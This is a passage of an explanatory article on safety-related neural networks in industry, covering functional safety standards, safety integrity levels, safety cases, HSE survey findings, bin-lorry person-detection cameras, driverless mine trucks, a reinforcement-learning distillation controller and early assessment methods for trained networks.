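# Safety-related neural networks in industry and the evidence regulators expect for them

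## What is a safety-related neural network, and what counts as evidence for it?

A safety-related neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples and is used where a wrong output could contribute to an injury. It might detect people in a camera image so that a machine can stop, or steer a vehicle around a factory. The subject takes its name from a review that Paulo Lisboa wrote for Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which published it in 2001. Engineers already had methods for showing that relays, valves and ordinary software were good enough to protect people. Those methods mostly depend on somebody first writing down what the system should do and then building it to match. Most of the difficulty with neural networks arises because nobody does this in any detail.

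### The network

A neural network is a mathematical function. Numbers go in, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and numbers come out, such as a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a person. In between are layers of simple units, and each unit computes

output = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the unit's inputs, the w's are its weights, b is a constant, and g is a fixed non-linear function. A common choice of g turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. One unit can do very little. Many thousands of them in layers can approximate extremely complicated relationships.

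Engineers choose the number and arrangement of units, but an algorithm sets the weights. In supervised learning, engineers collect inputs, label each with the right output, run them through the network and measure the error. The algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. After training, the weights usually stay fixed. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, mostly sets aside networks that keep learning in service, because someone would have to show that every possible later change in behaviour was safe.

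The code that multiplies and adds is ordinary software, and existing safety methods can deal with it. The problem is the weights, which hold what the network has learned about the task. They are often too complex for anyone to understand or verify, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. The written requirement may be only "identify humans in the image", but whether a man crouching behind a pallet counts as a human depends on the training images and their labels. The training data therefore becomes the real specification, as Adelard put it.

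Developers keep their data in separate sets. They use training data to set the network's weights, and validation data, often a sample held back from the same pool, to check progress and choose between versions. Test data should be independent of both and stay unused until the end, because a network can score well on examples that shaped it and badly on new ones. Picking the best of fifty versions by validation score also makes that score overstate how well the chosen version performs.

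Safety engineers and machine-learning developers use "validation" differently. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance for plants with major accident hazards, describes validation as a stage in the life of the whole safety system, between design and installation. It means confirming that the complete system meets its safety requirements for its intended use. A network can pass validation in the machine-learning sense when it has only been run on the developer's computer.

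### The machine around it

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. It excludes measures such as making a vehicle lighter and slower, which improve safety without relying on a system to act.

In large factories, for example, driverless vehicles carry loads along marked tracks. People can walk onto the tracks at any time, so the vehicles need collision protection, such as a laser scanner together with a safety bumper (ILO Encyclopaedia, 2011). The standards call the vehicle itself the equipment under control. Its ordinary control system follows the track, sets the speed and stops at the right station. A separate safety function stops the vehicle when somebody is in the way.

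That function needs a sensor (the scanner), logic to decide, and an actuator (the brake, plus a switch that cuts power to the motor). Engineers define the function from end to end, as Lundteigen's course text *Machine Safety* (2026) explains, so it fails if the brake doesn't work, even if the scanner is perfect. HSE also want protection to be sufficiently independent of control. Otherwise one fault could both send the vehicle towards a person and disable the brake.

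*Functional Safety of Control Systems* (2021), an alert from Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSA, reports that some operators had not realised their control systems were safeguards against major accidents, and had not managed them accordingly. The failures that concerned NOPSA included machinery moving without a command and interlocks failing to block a dangerous action.

### Two ways to fail

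A relay contact in the vehicle's brake circuit wears and one day sticks. This is a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when it will happen, but records from many relays give a usable failure rate. If the designer set the scanner's stopping zone at two metres but a fully loaded vehicle needs three, every fully loaded vehicle of that design will hit a person who steps out at two and a half metres. This is a systematic failure. Brazendale (1995) made a similar distinction between wear and tear and errors of specification and design. Correcting a systematic failure requires a change to the design, the procedures or the documents, rather than a spare part. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Failures and Failure Classification* that IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, classes software faults as systematic.

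Systematic causes were prominent in the accidents HSE studied. A news report, *60% of control system accidents `are waiting to happen`*, breaks down 34 incidents by primary cause: inadequate specification 44%, changes after commissioning 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation and commissioning 6%. The sample is small and old. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the analysis unchanged from its 1995 edition, though HSE maintain that the lessons still hold. If they do, this is a problem for neural networks, which have at best a partial specification.

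A network's errors are systematic in principle, since the same image and weights give the same answer. But nobody can list in advance which images will produce a wrong answer. Adelard therefore finds it more practical to treat the errors as random, while warning that engineers lack the techniques to model them accurately.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

IEC 61508 has four grades of reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). How reliability is measured depends on how often the safety function has to act. If it is needed no more than about once a year, engineers use the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when needed. If it acts more often or continuously, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour. The low-demand bands in the table below match those of the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. The hourly bands for SIL 1 to 3 are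 in Lundteigen, and the band for SIL 4 is in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*. The last column converts failures per hour into years of continuous running.

| Level | Low demand: PFD | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Years of running per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 |
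| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 |

People step in front of a factory vehicle every day, so its scanner belongs in the hourly column. A device that cuts the power if the speed controller runs away would be low demand. Suppose the controller runs away once in five years and the cut-off has a PFD of 0.01. The expected rate of uncontrolled runaways is then 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 a year, or one in 500 years. The risk assessment determines how rare that event has to be, and that limit determines the required SIL.

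Nobody may claim better than the bottom of the SIL 4 band for a single system. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the part of the standard that holds its definitions, puts the limits at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour. (HSE's guidance has 10⁻⁶ for the low-demand limit, which does not agree with the standard.)

Engineers can calculate these figures for hardware from component failure rates, but IEC concedes that they generally cannot do so for systematic failures. The standard still lets a developer claim the target figure for a safety function after meeting all of its requirements. Calling software "SIL 3" therefore means that it was developed with the methods the standard specifies for SIL 3. It does not mean that anyone has measured its failure rate. This arrangement rests on long experience with conventional software.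 It does not carry over easily to neural networks, because the techniques for building them are very different from those that conventional safety standards recommend, as IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) points out.

### Where the network sits

The evidence required for a network depends heavily on what the network does. If a camera and a network replace a vehicle's laser scanner, the brake depends on the network's output. The network is then performing the safety function, and if it fails to detect a person, that person may be injured.

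Alternatively, a designer can keep the scanner and let a network do the steering. If the network steers badly, the scanner and bumper should still stop the vehicle, so most of the safety evidence needs to be about this conventional equipment. The network still has to be considered, because erratic driving will make the scanner intervene more often, and HSE expect designers to allow for that. They also count a control system as safety-related if the argument that the risk is tolerable relies on a claim that the system fails less than once in 100,000 hours.

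A third network might analyse vibration and warn a technician that the brakes are wearing out. A person makes the decision, but that offers limited protection. HSE's typical figure for an operator failing to take the correct action on demand is 1 in 10, and it thinks the best achievable is 1 in 100, with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Even the lower figure assumes the operator can tell that something is wrong, which may be hard if the network gives no warning.

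Finally, engineers might use a network only during design, for example to generate difficult scenes for testing the scanner. The network is never installed on the vehicle. It could still cause harm by leaving out an important scene, but people have time to check its output before they rely on it.

The standards use the term "safety-related system" only for a system that carries out a safety function, which would include the camera and exclude the design-office tool. In the wider sense, all four networks are safety-related, because a failure of any of them could contribute to harm. The Bureau of Indian Standards text formalizes these differences as a scale of usage levels.

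### Who has to be convinced

The duty holder, the company that creates the risk, has the first responsibility. For the driverless vehicle, this is the factory's operator. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, guidance for its own inspectors, states that duty holders must assess the risk, introduce measures to control it, and maintain the equipment those measures rely on. In Europe, the manufacturer must also assess the machine's risks and sign a declaration that the machine conforms to the law. Lundteigen notes that a factory that buys a vehicle and then modifies its functions can become a machine builder under the law. A factory could plausibly do this unintentionally by retrofitting a neural network.

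Standards bodies such as the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write down what the technical community agrees is good practice. Their standards are recommendations until a law, a contract or a regulator makes them binding. The IEC does not certify products. Independent assessors do, by checking a design and its paperwork against the standard. Regulators enforce the law and can inspect a site and order dangerous work to stop.

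The IET, a professional body for engineers, says British enforcing authorities expect companies to demonstrate safety where necessary. For established technology, companies normally do this by showing that they conform to standards. Where no suitable standard exists, they can argue from first principles, and the IET expects AI to need arguments of this kind.

### The safety case

Such an argument usually takes the form of a safety case, which uses reasoning and evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. "Assurance case" is the broader term for this kind of argument about any property, such as security. A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and if it is written in prose, readers can easily lose track of which test supports which claim. Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly and colleagues at the University of York developed in the 1990s,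 lays the argument out as a diagram. Here are its main boxes, with entries for a vehicle that relies on a camera and a network to detect people.

| Box | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The vehicle stops before it strikes a person |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the claim breaks down into smaller claims | Argue separately about detection, logic and braking |
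| Solution | Circle | A pointer to evidence | Brake tests at full load; detection results on test images |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The conditions under which the claim applies | Hall 2, indoor lighting, loads up to 500 kg |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Something the argument takes as true | People in the hall walk and do not cycle |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice | Why detection, logic and braking cover the whole function |

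Arrows run from each goal down through strategies and smaller goals to the circles at the bottom, which point to the evidence. A small diamond under a goal marks a claim that still lacks support. The diagram makes missing evidence easy to spot, but it is less help with weak evidence, because a circle looks the same whether it points to ten test images or ten million.

Evidence may concern the product or the process that made it. Product evidence describes the finished system, such as its measured braking distance or the share of people the network missed in testing. Process evidence describes how people worked, including whether they did the hazard analysis before the design, who checked the image labels, and whether anyone can say exactly which data produced the installed version. Assessors generally want both, because a careful team can still build something dangerous and a carelessly built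 system can pass a test by luck.

British nuclear policy explicitly requires both kinds of evidence for a computer-based system. Developers must demonstrate "Production Excellence" at every stage from specification to commissioning, and there must also be "Independent Confidence Building Measures", a separate and thorough assessment of whether the system is fit for its purpose. Adelard expect the same two demonstrations for systems that contain AI, and find both harder to supply. Process evidence is harder because there is little settled good practice to comply with. Compliance might not achieve much anyway, since it is meant to catch faults at each step between intention and finished code, and nobody can trace those steps in a trained network. Product evidence is harder because assessors can often do little more than feed the network inputs and look at the outputs, and there are far too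 many possible camera images to cover. A small network that reads four temperature sensors should be much easier to examine than one that reads a million pixels.

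## Where does industry use neural networks in safety-related work?

Lisboa's 2001 review described industrial uses of neural networks. In 2024 HSE investigated what AI British workplaces were using, and *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. HSE asked about all kinds of AI, so the figures include both chatbots that draft documents and cameras that stop machines.

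### The HSE survey

HSE staff entered examples they knew of into a database. Between August and November 2024, people in industry also answered an anonymous online survey, which HSE publicised mainly on LinkedIn. The researchers started with 294 entries and removed 47, mostly duplicates, wish lists and complaints about AI. That left 247 use cases from 14 sectors, 150 of them from the survey.

A language model then sorted the cases. It converted each written description and each category definition into a list of numbers, and picked the category whose numbers were most similar to the description's. If no category was similar enough, the case went into "Other". The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

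| Category | Share | Cases | What the systems mostly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and safety management | 25.9% | 64 | Draft risk assessments and procedures, analyse accident reports |
| Control of plant or equipment | 21.0% | 52 | Steer vehicles, move robots, adjust industrial processes |
| Occupational monitoring | 16.2% | 40 | Watch workers, drivers and sites, and raise alarms |
| Maintenance | 3.6% | 9 | Predict failures, examine inspection images |
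| Other | 33.2% | 82 | Unclassified |

Only the control category consists mainly of systems that act on equipment, and even that includes some data analysis. Monitoring systems usually warn somebody or send a report. Health and safety management consists mostly of text tools. A finer classification of the same cases put 25.1% of them under generating safety documents. A mistake in a risk assessment written by a chatbot could eventually hurt someone, but a manager has time to read the document first, and the chatbot isn't connected to a machine.

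In about one case in five, the system acts on equipment. Nobody knows how many of those systems contain a neural network, because the survey labels most of them with the broader term "machine learning". The maintenance figure is probably too low. The maintenance category is defined to include automated inspection, but the finer breakdown puts 6.1% of cases under drone inspection and another 3.6% under predictive maintenance.

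These shares are not estimates for British industry as a whole, because the respondents selected themselves. HSE also recruited through its own newsletter, with *Help shape the future of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and health and safety* (2024). The newsletter's readers are more likely to write risk assessments than to program robots, which might partly explain why documents were the largest category. The researchers had no time to pilot the questions. When they checked the automated sorting on a sample of 100 descriptions, it was right for 84% (plus or minus 7.1 points) in the broad scheme and 87% (plus or minus 6.6) in the finer one. Most of the errors were descriptions of several uses that were sorted into "Other", so the named categories are probably all somewhat too small.

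For computer vision, 23.5% of the answers about the underlying technology were "don't know", though this is only around six answers from about 25 cases. Chambers and colleagues suggest that companies often buy complete camera systems without realising they contain neural networks. If so, these companies are badly placed to collect evidence. A factory that thinks it has bought an ordinary sensor is still the duty holder, but it won't ask which images were used to train it, how many people the system missed in testing, or whether a software update changed the weights.

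### The camera behind the bin lorry

One of the survey's examples is a system that prevents the bin lift on a refuse lorry from operating while a worker is in the danger zone. In automatic mode, a sensor starts the lift when a bin arrives. The sensor can't reliably distinguish a bin from a person, according to *Safety in the operation of automatic bin lifting equipment on RCVs* (2024), guidance that the Waste Industry Safety and Health Forum wrote with HSE's support. A worker who leans in to clear spilt rubbish can start the lift, which can throw him into the hopper where the lorry compacts its load. In January 2023, a refuse worker in Coventry set off such a sensor, the lift caught his coat, and the machinery crushed him to death, according to Cleanzine's *Unite lambasts bin lorry firm charging £ thousands for safety upgrade* (2025).

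Jones's *Update from WISH* describes HSE's review of 513 entries from 2012 to 2022 in Britain's register of compulsory accident reports. There were 124 major injuries, and in 30 cases the lorry's lift had picked somebody up. HSE told manufacturers that people often escaped a fatal crushing only because a colleague hit the emergency stop or because the lorry did not compact after every lift. HSE called this "relying on luck" rather than managing the risk.

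Neural networks are attractive for bin lorries because they can distinguish people from bins. A sensor that stopped the lift whenever anything entered the zone would be useless, since bins have to enter it. MOBA's *BinStop technology launched to prevent bin lift accidents* describes a system in which a camera monitors the area behind the lorry and AI software determines whether a person is there. If so, the machine's controller blocks the lifter until the person leaves. Transport Engineer's *Fleetclear improves bin lifting operation safety* covers a rival product that filters out non-human objects to avoid needless stops. Such a filter could dangerously exclude a person too, for instance a man bent double behind a sack.

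If the network misses someone, nothing happens unless they also set off the lift. The camera is there to prevent that accident, and when it fails, the protection left is training and a colleague near the emergency stop, much the same as before. If the network reports people who aren't there, the lift stops and the crew lose time. Enough false stops would tempt a crew to disable the system. WISH's *Safe use of automatic bin lifts FAQs sheet* (2024) advises buyers to ask what prevents this, whether the safeguard acts quickly enough and what cleaning it needs.

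WISH's target for a physical safeguard is performance level d, a grade in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 that covers the same range of dangerous failures per hour as SIL 2. The safeguard must also fail to a safe state. In January 2024 WISH warned operators considering interim fixes that camera and AI recognition were not generally considered a primary control measure. By November a forthcoming British annex to the bin-lift standard acknowledged that vision systems and AI had become more common. Jones listed what the annex would require of new lorries, including distinguishing people from bins and stopping if anyone enters the danger zone, and said it allowed a mix of technologies. He also cautioned that every available upgrade left some risk and that some had not yet been proven in use.

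MOBA's announcement doesn't state a performance level or how often the system misses people. The lorry maker Dennis Eagle launched a similar camera in September 2026. The company's *Introducing CrewSense AI* calls the camera an "operational behaviour system" that responds automatically to non-standard actions by the crew, and it doesn't state a performance level either. A buyer could easily mistake a product like this for a safety function, when the maker has only promised to improve the crew's habits.

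Conventional sensors also have gaps. A British government *Product Safety Report* of April 2026 found that ultrasonic detectors under one manufacturer's lifts could miss anyone within 500 mm of the sensor face, so the descending lift could crush them. This defect is serious, but an engineer can mark the blind spot on a plan of the lorry and add another sensor to cover it. There is no equivalent way to map the images in which a neural network fails to recognise a person.

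Road trials can find some of these images. In November 2023 a recycling lorry in Auckland ran for a month with a system that stops its side arm when a pedestrian comes too close, and raises the arm if that is safe. NZ Trucking's *Auckland trials uses AI in waste collection trucks* explains that the driver could press a button after an alert to record what was outside. This is a good way to collect false alarms, but it won't record the people the network missed, because they produce no alert.

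### Alarms on loaders and excavators

The same kind of detection can be used without any connection to the machine's controls. WorkSafe Queensland's *PRM Engineering Services Pty Limited* describes cameras on loaders, excavators and refuse trucks that send images to a neural network. An alarm sounds if anything looks like a person or part of one. The driver must then notice the alarm, understand it and brake in time. If the network misses someone, no alarm sounds, so the driver cannot tell from the system that the area isn't clear.

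HSE maintain in *Wheeled loading shovels in waste and recycling* that, until camera systems are proven and widely available, strictly separating vehicles from pedestrians is the only effective control for poor forward visibility. A site that follows this advice can still fit the alarm, but its safety argument relies on barriers and separate routes.

### Driverless trucks in mines and quarries

Mining and quarrying barely appear in the HSE data, yet they use some of the largest fleets of driverless vehicles. *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the Chinese company CiDi has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China. At the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved over 500 million tonnes (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026). Volvo's much smaller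 operation passed 3 million tonnes in September 2026 (Borrás, *Full Self Hauling*, 2026).

The technology is also spreading to sites with less experience of it. The building materials company Heidelberg Materials has ordered a driverless haulage system for an Australian quarry, according to Cassels (2026) in *Epiroc to deploy LinkOA for driverless haulage at Australian quarry*. Komatsu and the software company TIER IV are developing three driverless dump trucks for quarries and construction sites, which are due to be deployed in 2027, according to The Construction Index's *Komatsu to develop driverless dump truck systems* (2026).

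A driverless truck has to work out where it is, choose a path and speed, and stop for obstacles. It can do much of this with satellite positioning, a stored map and radar or laser scanners, so the size of a fleet doesn't show how much it relies on neural networks. Where a network interprets the camera images, a very heavy truck could hit a person or vehicle that the network misses. Harrison's *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors?* lists fail-safe controls on the vehicles and zones that people may not enter among the other protections that industry reported to HSE.

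The trucks have hauled half a billion tonnes, which is good evidence that they can haul ore. But they worked in a zone without people, and if hardly anyone ever stepped in front of one, the operating record is very weak evidence that they would stop for a pedestrian. A company that moved the same system to a busy construction site could not rely on that record.

### A distillation column in Japan

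ENEOS Materials uses a column at its synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi to purify butadiene, a raw material. The liquid level has to stay steady while the column uses as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, conventional automatic control had not achieved this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

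The control-system maker Yokogawa replaced the manual adjustments with reinforcement learning. The program tries out actions in a simulation, receives a score for the results, and gradually comes to favour actions that score well. (Yokogawa's algorithm uses kernel functions, another way of fitting a function to data, so it isn't strictly a neural network. Its behaviour still comes from training, and most of the same questions about evidence arise.)

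Engineers built the simulator from plant data and trained the model on it. They trained the model further whenever they could not explain what it was doing. For six months it only recommended valve settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. It first controlled the valves directly on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover. ENEOS formally adopted it in 2023 after nearly a year of trials, and Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. Control Global, in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, reports that it has now run for more than four years without model-related problems.

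A bad valve setting would disturb the level, which can spoil the product and waste steam. An ENEOS manager said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limit what the model may do, the plant's alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch back to ordinary control.

The operators may be a weaker barrier than they seem. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that during the 35 days, several of them telephoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Those moves turned out to be fine, and the operators are now comfortable leaving the AI alone. They now have less reason to question its next strange move, which might be a mistake.

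The accounts also differ over which model produced the record. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said the same model stayed in use after the plant was changed during a maintenance shutdown, and presented this as a sign of robustness. Its later account says a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Even if one model had run for all four years, that is only about 35,000 hours, and the weakest SIL 1 target is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A flawless record of this length therefore could not support a SIL claim. ENEOS does not need a SIL claim for the AI as long as the interlocks can keep the plant safe whatever the AI does to the valves.

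### Inspection images

Drones photograph bridges, cranes and confined spaces, and a neural network checks the pictures for signs of damage. Chambers and colleagues also list checking heavy goods vehicles and monitoring fairground rides. Adelard mention detecting anomalies in inspection data as a possible nuclear use, and note that many of the nuclear proposals are for design and maintenance, where the output may be easier to verify.

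Two procedures that both count on paper as human review of the AI's output can differ in how much they help. In one, the inspector looks at every image and the network only marks places that deserve attention. He is then about as likely to find a crack the network misses as he would be without the network, provided he doesn't start to skim. In the other, he opens only the images the network has flagged, so nobody checks the rest, and a part with a missed crack stays in service until the next inspection or until it breaks.

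### How often is the network the last safeguard?

The survey doesn't show how many of the 52 control systems have a conventional backup. Respondents said they used human approval for high-risk decisions, separate safety systems without AI, automatic shutdown when the system detects an error, testing, monitoring and audits, but Chambers and colleagues don't say how many respondents used each safeguard.

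Some controls also protect against less than their names suggest. Automatic shutdown works when the system can detect a fault, such as a dead camera. If a network classifies an image of a person as empty road, the system detects no error and nothing triggers the shutdown. Human approval suits documents, or the CCTV system in one survey entry, where supervisors review footage of possible rule violations. It does not help when a bin lift starts moving while somebody is leaning over it.

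Of these deployments, the Yokkaichi column has the clearest conventional protection to back up its learned component, and the bin-lift camera has the least. On many lorries, the camera is the last automatic safeguard once a worker has triggered the lift, and it was added because the existing safeguards were inadequate. The driverless trucks are probably somewhere in between, depending on how well each site keeps people out.

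### Accidents and near misses

Little public information exists about accidents involving learned components in industry. HSE asked survey respondents about potential risks but not whether anyone had been hurt. The 513 accident reports cover bin lifts in general and end in 2022, before MOBA launched its camera system. The accounts of the deployments above include no injuries caused by a network's mistake, but most of that information came from manufacturers and their customers, who publish figures such as tonnes moved and steam saved rather than reports of near misses.

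This lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. HSE believe that many near misses with bin lifts go unreported because workers have strong reasons to keep quiet. A neural network's role in an accident can also be hard to identify, because the report may record only that a vehicle struck a pedestrian. To attribute the collision to a network, an investigator would have to know that the vehicle had one, and would need the images and outputs from the seconds before impact. Fleetclear offers video and vehicle data for each activation of its bin-lift system, but an investigator would learn more from the occasions when a person was present and the system did not activate.

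## What did the first reviews and assessment methods ask for?

HSE commissioned Lisboa's review and published it as Contract Research Report 327. British industry was already interested in neural networks by then. *Industrial application of neural networks* (Lennox, 2001) summarised a two-year programme in which a university, the computer services company EDS and 24 other companies investigated networks for monitoring and controlling industrial processes. RSSB, Britain's rail safety and standards body, followed with a project called *The use of neural networks in the rail industry*, which ended in 2003. It wanted to learn the strengths and weaknesses of networks and where the railways might use them.

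In 2003, *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, by Kurd and Kelly of the University of York, cited Lisboa's review as an extensive survey of safety-related uses but did not discuss its recommendations. Kurd and Kelly thought networks had been limited to advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. Researchers disagreed about what such an argument would need. A group at Aston University thought good statistics could provide most of it, while Kurd and Kelly thought someone had to understand how the network worked internally.

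### The missing specification

Morgan and Austin (1995) had already explained in *Safety critical neural networks* why the usual methods did not fit. Engineers could not specify a network in a way that was "not open to misinterpretation", and people tend to use networks on problems that are hard to define formally. Morgan and Austin therefore expected existing verification methods to fail, and thought more complete testing might have to replace them. They were tempted to think that, if a clear specification did exist, proving that a network met it would be easier than for ordinary software, because a network has a simple structure and suitable statistical methods exist.

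They also pointed out that engineers normally cope with a complicated design by dividing it into components. A network can be one component of a larger system, but it is hard to divide further, so it may stay too complex to analyse.

### Treating the network as a statistical model

Aston worked with Lloyd's Register, a commercial safety assessor with long experience of conventional software. In *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, Nabney, Paven and colleagues (1997) compared the program that trains and runs a network to a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into machine code. The program is the same for every application, and assessors can check it by ordinary means. The trained weights are more like the machine code, except that they aren't produced from readable text. Nabney and colleagues concluded that any assessment of the weights has to be statistical. They thought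 this might be an advantage, since safety cases usually aim to show that the probability of failure is below some limit.

The method covered two common types of network, used either to sort inputs into classes or to predict a number. The group estimated that 70 to 80% of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control were of this kind. Paven (1996), in a thesis on the same work, defended the narrow scope by arguing that a framework for every type of network might be too general to catch serious mistakes specific to one type.

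Nabney and colleagues wanted evidence about both the development process and the finished product. Much of the checking concerns data, which developers should control as strictly as their design documents because the data has become part of the program. Developers should train a range of models, with simple ones as benchmarks, and start training several times from different random weights, since a single run can settle on a poor solution. They also need to record the random seeds, which are the numbers that fix those starting weights, or nobody can repeat the experiment.

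The most useful part of the method is probably its treatment of unfamiliar inputs. Networks are usually much more accurate when they interpolate, working among examples like those in training, than when they extrapolate. With several inputs, it can be hard to tell which is happening. Suppose the training data for an engine model covers speeds from 500 to 3,000 revolutions per minute and loads from 10% to 100%, but has no examples close to full load at 500 revolutions per minute. That combination is within both ranges, but the network would still be extrapolating. Nabney and colleagues therefore defined interpolation by the density of the training data, because a network could do almost anything where examples are too sparse to constrain its behaviour.

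The first reviews and assessment methods recommended that safety-critical networks have a monitor that measures how novel each input is, an idea from a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. The monitor can identify outputs that are likely to be unreliable. Together with accuracy checks, it can also reveal drift, a change in the process that produces the data. Most networks are built on the assumption that this process stays the same.

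Error bars are a related safeguard. The network gives a range of likely values, y ± s, instead of a single prediction y. In a simple version,

s² = s²(noise) + s²(weights)

where s²(noise) is the scatter in the measurements and s²(weights) reflects the fact that a different sample of training data would have produced different weights. The uncertainty about the weights tends to be larger where training data is thin, so wide error bars can also warn of an unfamiliar input.

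### A sleep monitor and an engine controller

The group tested the method on two real applications, with software assessors from Lloyd's Register taking part. Questar, a product from Oxford University and Oxford Instruments, used a neural network to interpret recordings of brain activity from patients with suspected sleep disorders. An expert took about an hour to analyse one night's recording by hand in 30-second steps, while Questar took ten seconds and scored the patient's wakefulness for every second.

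The assessors could establish that the developers had worked carefully. The experiments were repeatable, and a systematic search gave good grounds for thinking the network's size was close to optimal. The developers had compared its output with manual analysis on 7,200 test samples and run diagnostic tests under clinical conditions.

The assessors could not establish how representative the data was. For example, nobody knew what would happen with a different type of recorder. No one had asked clinicians how serious each kind of misclassification would be, and the developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project.

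Two of the findings look worse from a safety point of view. Questar tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and it had no monitor to detect this. A person detector with the same flaw might report "nobody there" whenever its input was unfamiliar. The developers had also constructed error bars, but these were not reliable on new data. This is a problem for the assessment method too, since error bars were one of its main ways of identifying when not to trust a network.

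The other application was an early prototype that Aston was developing with a maker of engine management systems. Conventional controllers look up ignition timing and fuel volume in tables, which engineers fill in by laborious experiment. Many entries stay empty, so the controller interpolates between the measured ones, and the Aston team wanted a neural network to do this interpolation. The assessors thought the technical work was generally good, but they found the performance requirements incomplete and had trouble tracing design features back to them. The team had also assumed, without checking, that the noise in the data was the same everywhere. If the noise is greater at high load, error bars based on that assumption will be too narrow there.

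Nabney and colleagues concluded that formal proof was generally impractical, but that assessors should be able to verify and validate a carefully developed network about as effectively as conventional software. This looks too optimistic given what they had tested. Questar was a diagnostic aid, the engine controller had been shown to be feasible on only part of the problem, and neither was a safety function. The group still had to work on integrity levels, tests of data quality and networks in closed-loop control (where the output affects the next input), which are most of the things a regulator would ask about. The lead engineers on both applications found the procedure convincing, although the engine project came from the same university as the method.

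### Why good test results were not enough

Kurd and Kelly accepted that a safety case needs testing but objected that earlier work offered little else. Following the British defence standard for safety-related software, they also wanted arguments based on analysis, which required knowing what function the network had learned and how it could cause harm.

An overall test score can mislead. For example, two networks might each miss one person in a hundred. Network A misses people in occasional blurred frames and finds them again a moment later, while network B misses everyone who is crouching. B is much more dangerous in a place where people crouch to clear spills. To discover the difference, somebody has to think to test for crouching, or be able to see from the network itself that it relies on upright figures.

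Kurd and Kelly thought the available improvements left this problem unsolved. Developers could reduce the error on test data by combining several networks built in different ways, but nobody could then say what function each network performed. Error bars might help with uncertainty about the outputs, but the network would still be a black box.

The Aston group could reasonably have replied that the target for a safety function is itself a probability of failure, and that a large enough test on representative data estimates this directly, whether or not anyone understands the weights. But the estimate depends heavily on the data being representative, and Nabney and colleagues conceded that there were few objective tests for this. If the test data contains no crouching people, more of the same data won't reveal the problem.

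Neither side could offer a complete argument, so the obvious compromise was to leave the final decision to a person. Nuclear operators already had experience with computerised advice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described expert systems as powerful tools for giving plant operators timely advice. It thought neural networks had matured enough for serious use, but urged care over validation and human factors. An advisory role limits what a network can do by itself, but it also makes part of the safety argument depend on the operator, who makes mistakes too.

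### The four criteria

Kurd and Kelly drew their alternative in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in a safety-critical setting, and four lower goals support that claim.

| Criterion | What the developer must show | Evidence that might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct function | The network's outputs match the intended function, or a part of it | Analysis of what the units and weights contribute |
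| Predictable and repeatable behaviour | New learning does not spoil outputs that were already right | Limits on learning that come from hazard analysis |
| Tolerance of faulty inputs | The network stays safe when an input is outside the specified set | Detecting and suppressing the input, or moving to a safe state |
| No hazardous outputs | The output is not hazardous, whatever the input | Bounds on the output, or a monitor |

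Kurd and Kelly let developers show that the network had learned just part of the intended function, as long as they could identify and control all the hazards within that part. They thought this was more realistic than requiring the entire function. They were stricter about the evidence, and held that varying the inputs and watching how the outputs change would not be enough to show correct function, because the network remains a black box. Whether the network had to tolerate faulty inputs depended on the application.

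The criteria suit some networks much better than others. If a network sets a valve, engineers can often say which positions are dangerous and block them, as the fixed rules at Yokkaichi do. A network that reports whether a person is behind a bin lorry has only two answers, and both are sometimes correct, so no limit on its output can catch a wrong "nobody there". The demand for correct function also assumes that somebody can state the intended function, so Morgan and Austin's problem applies here too.

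### A network built from rules

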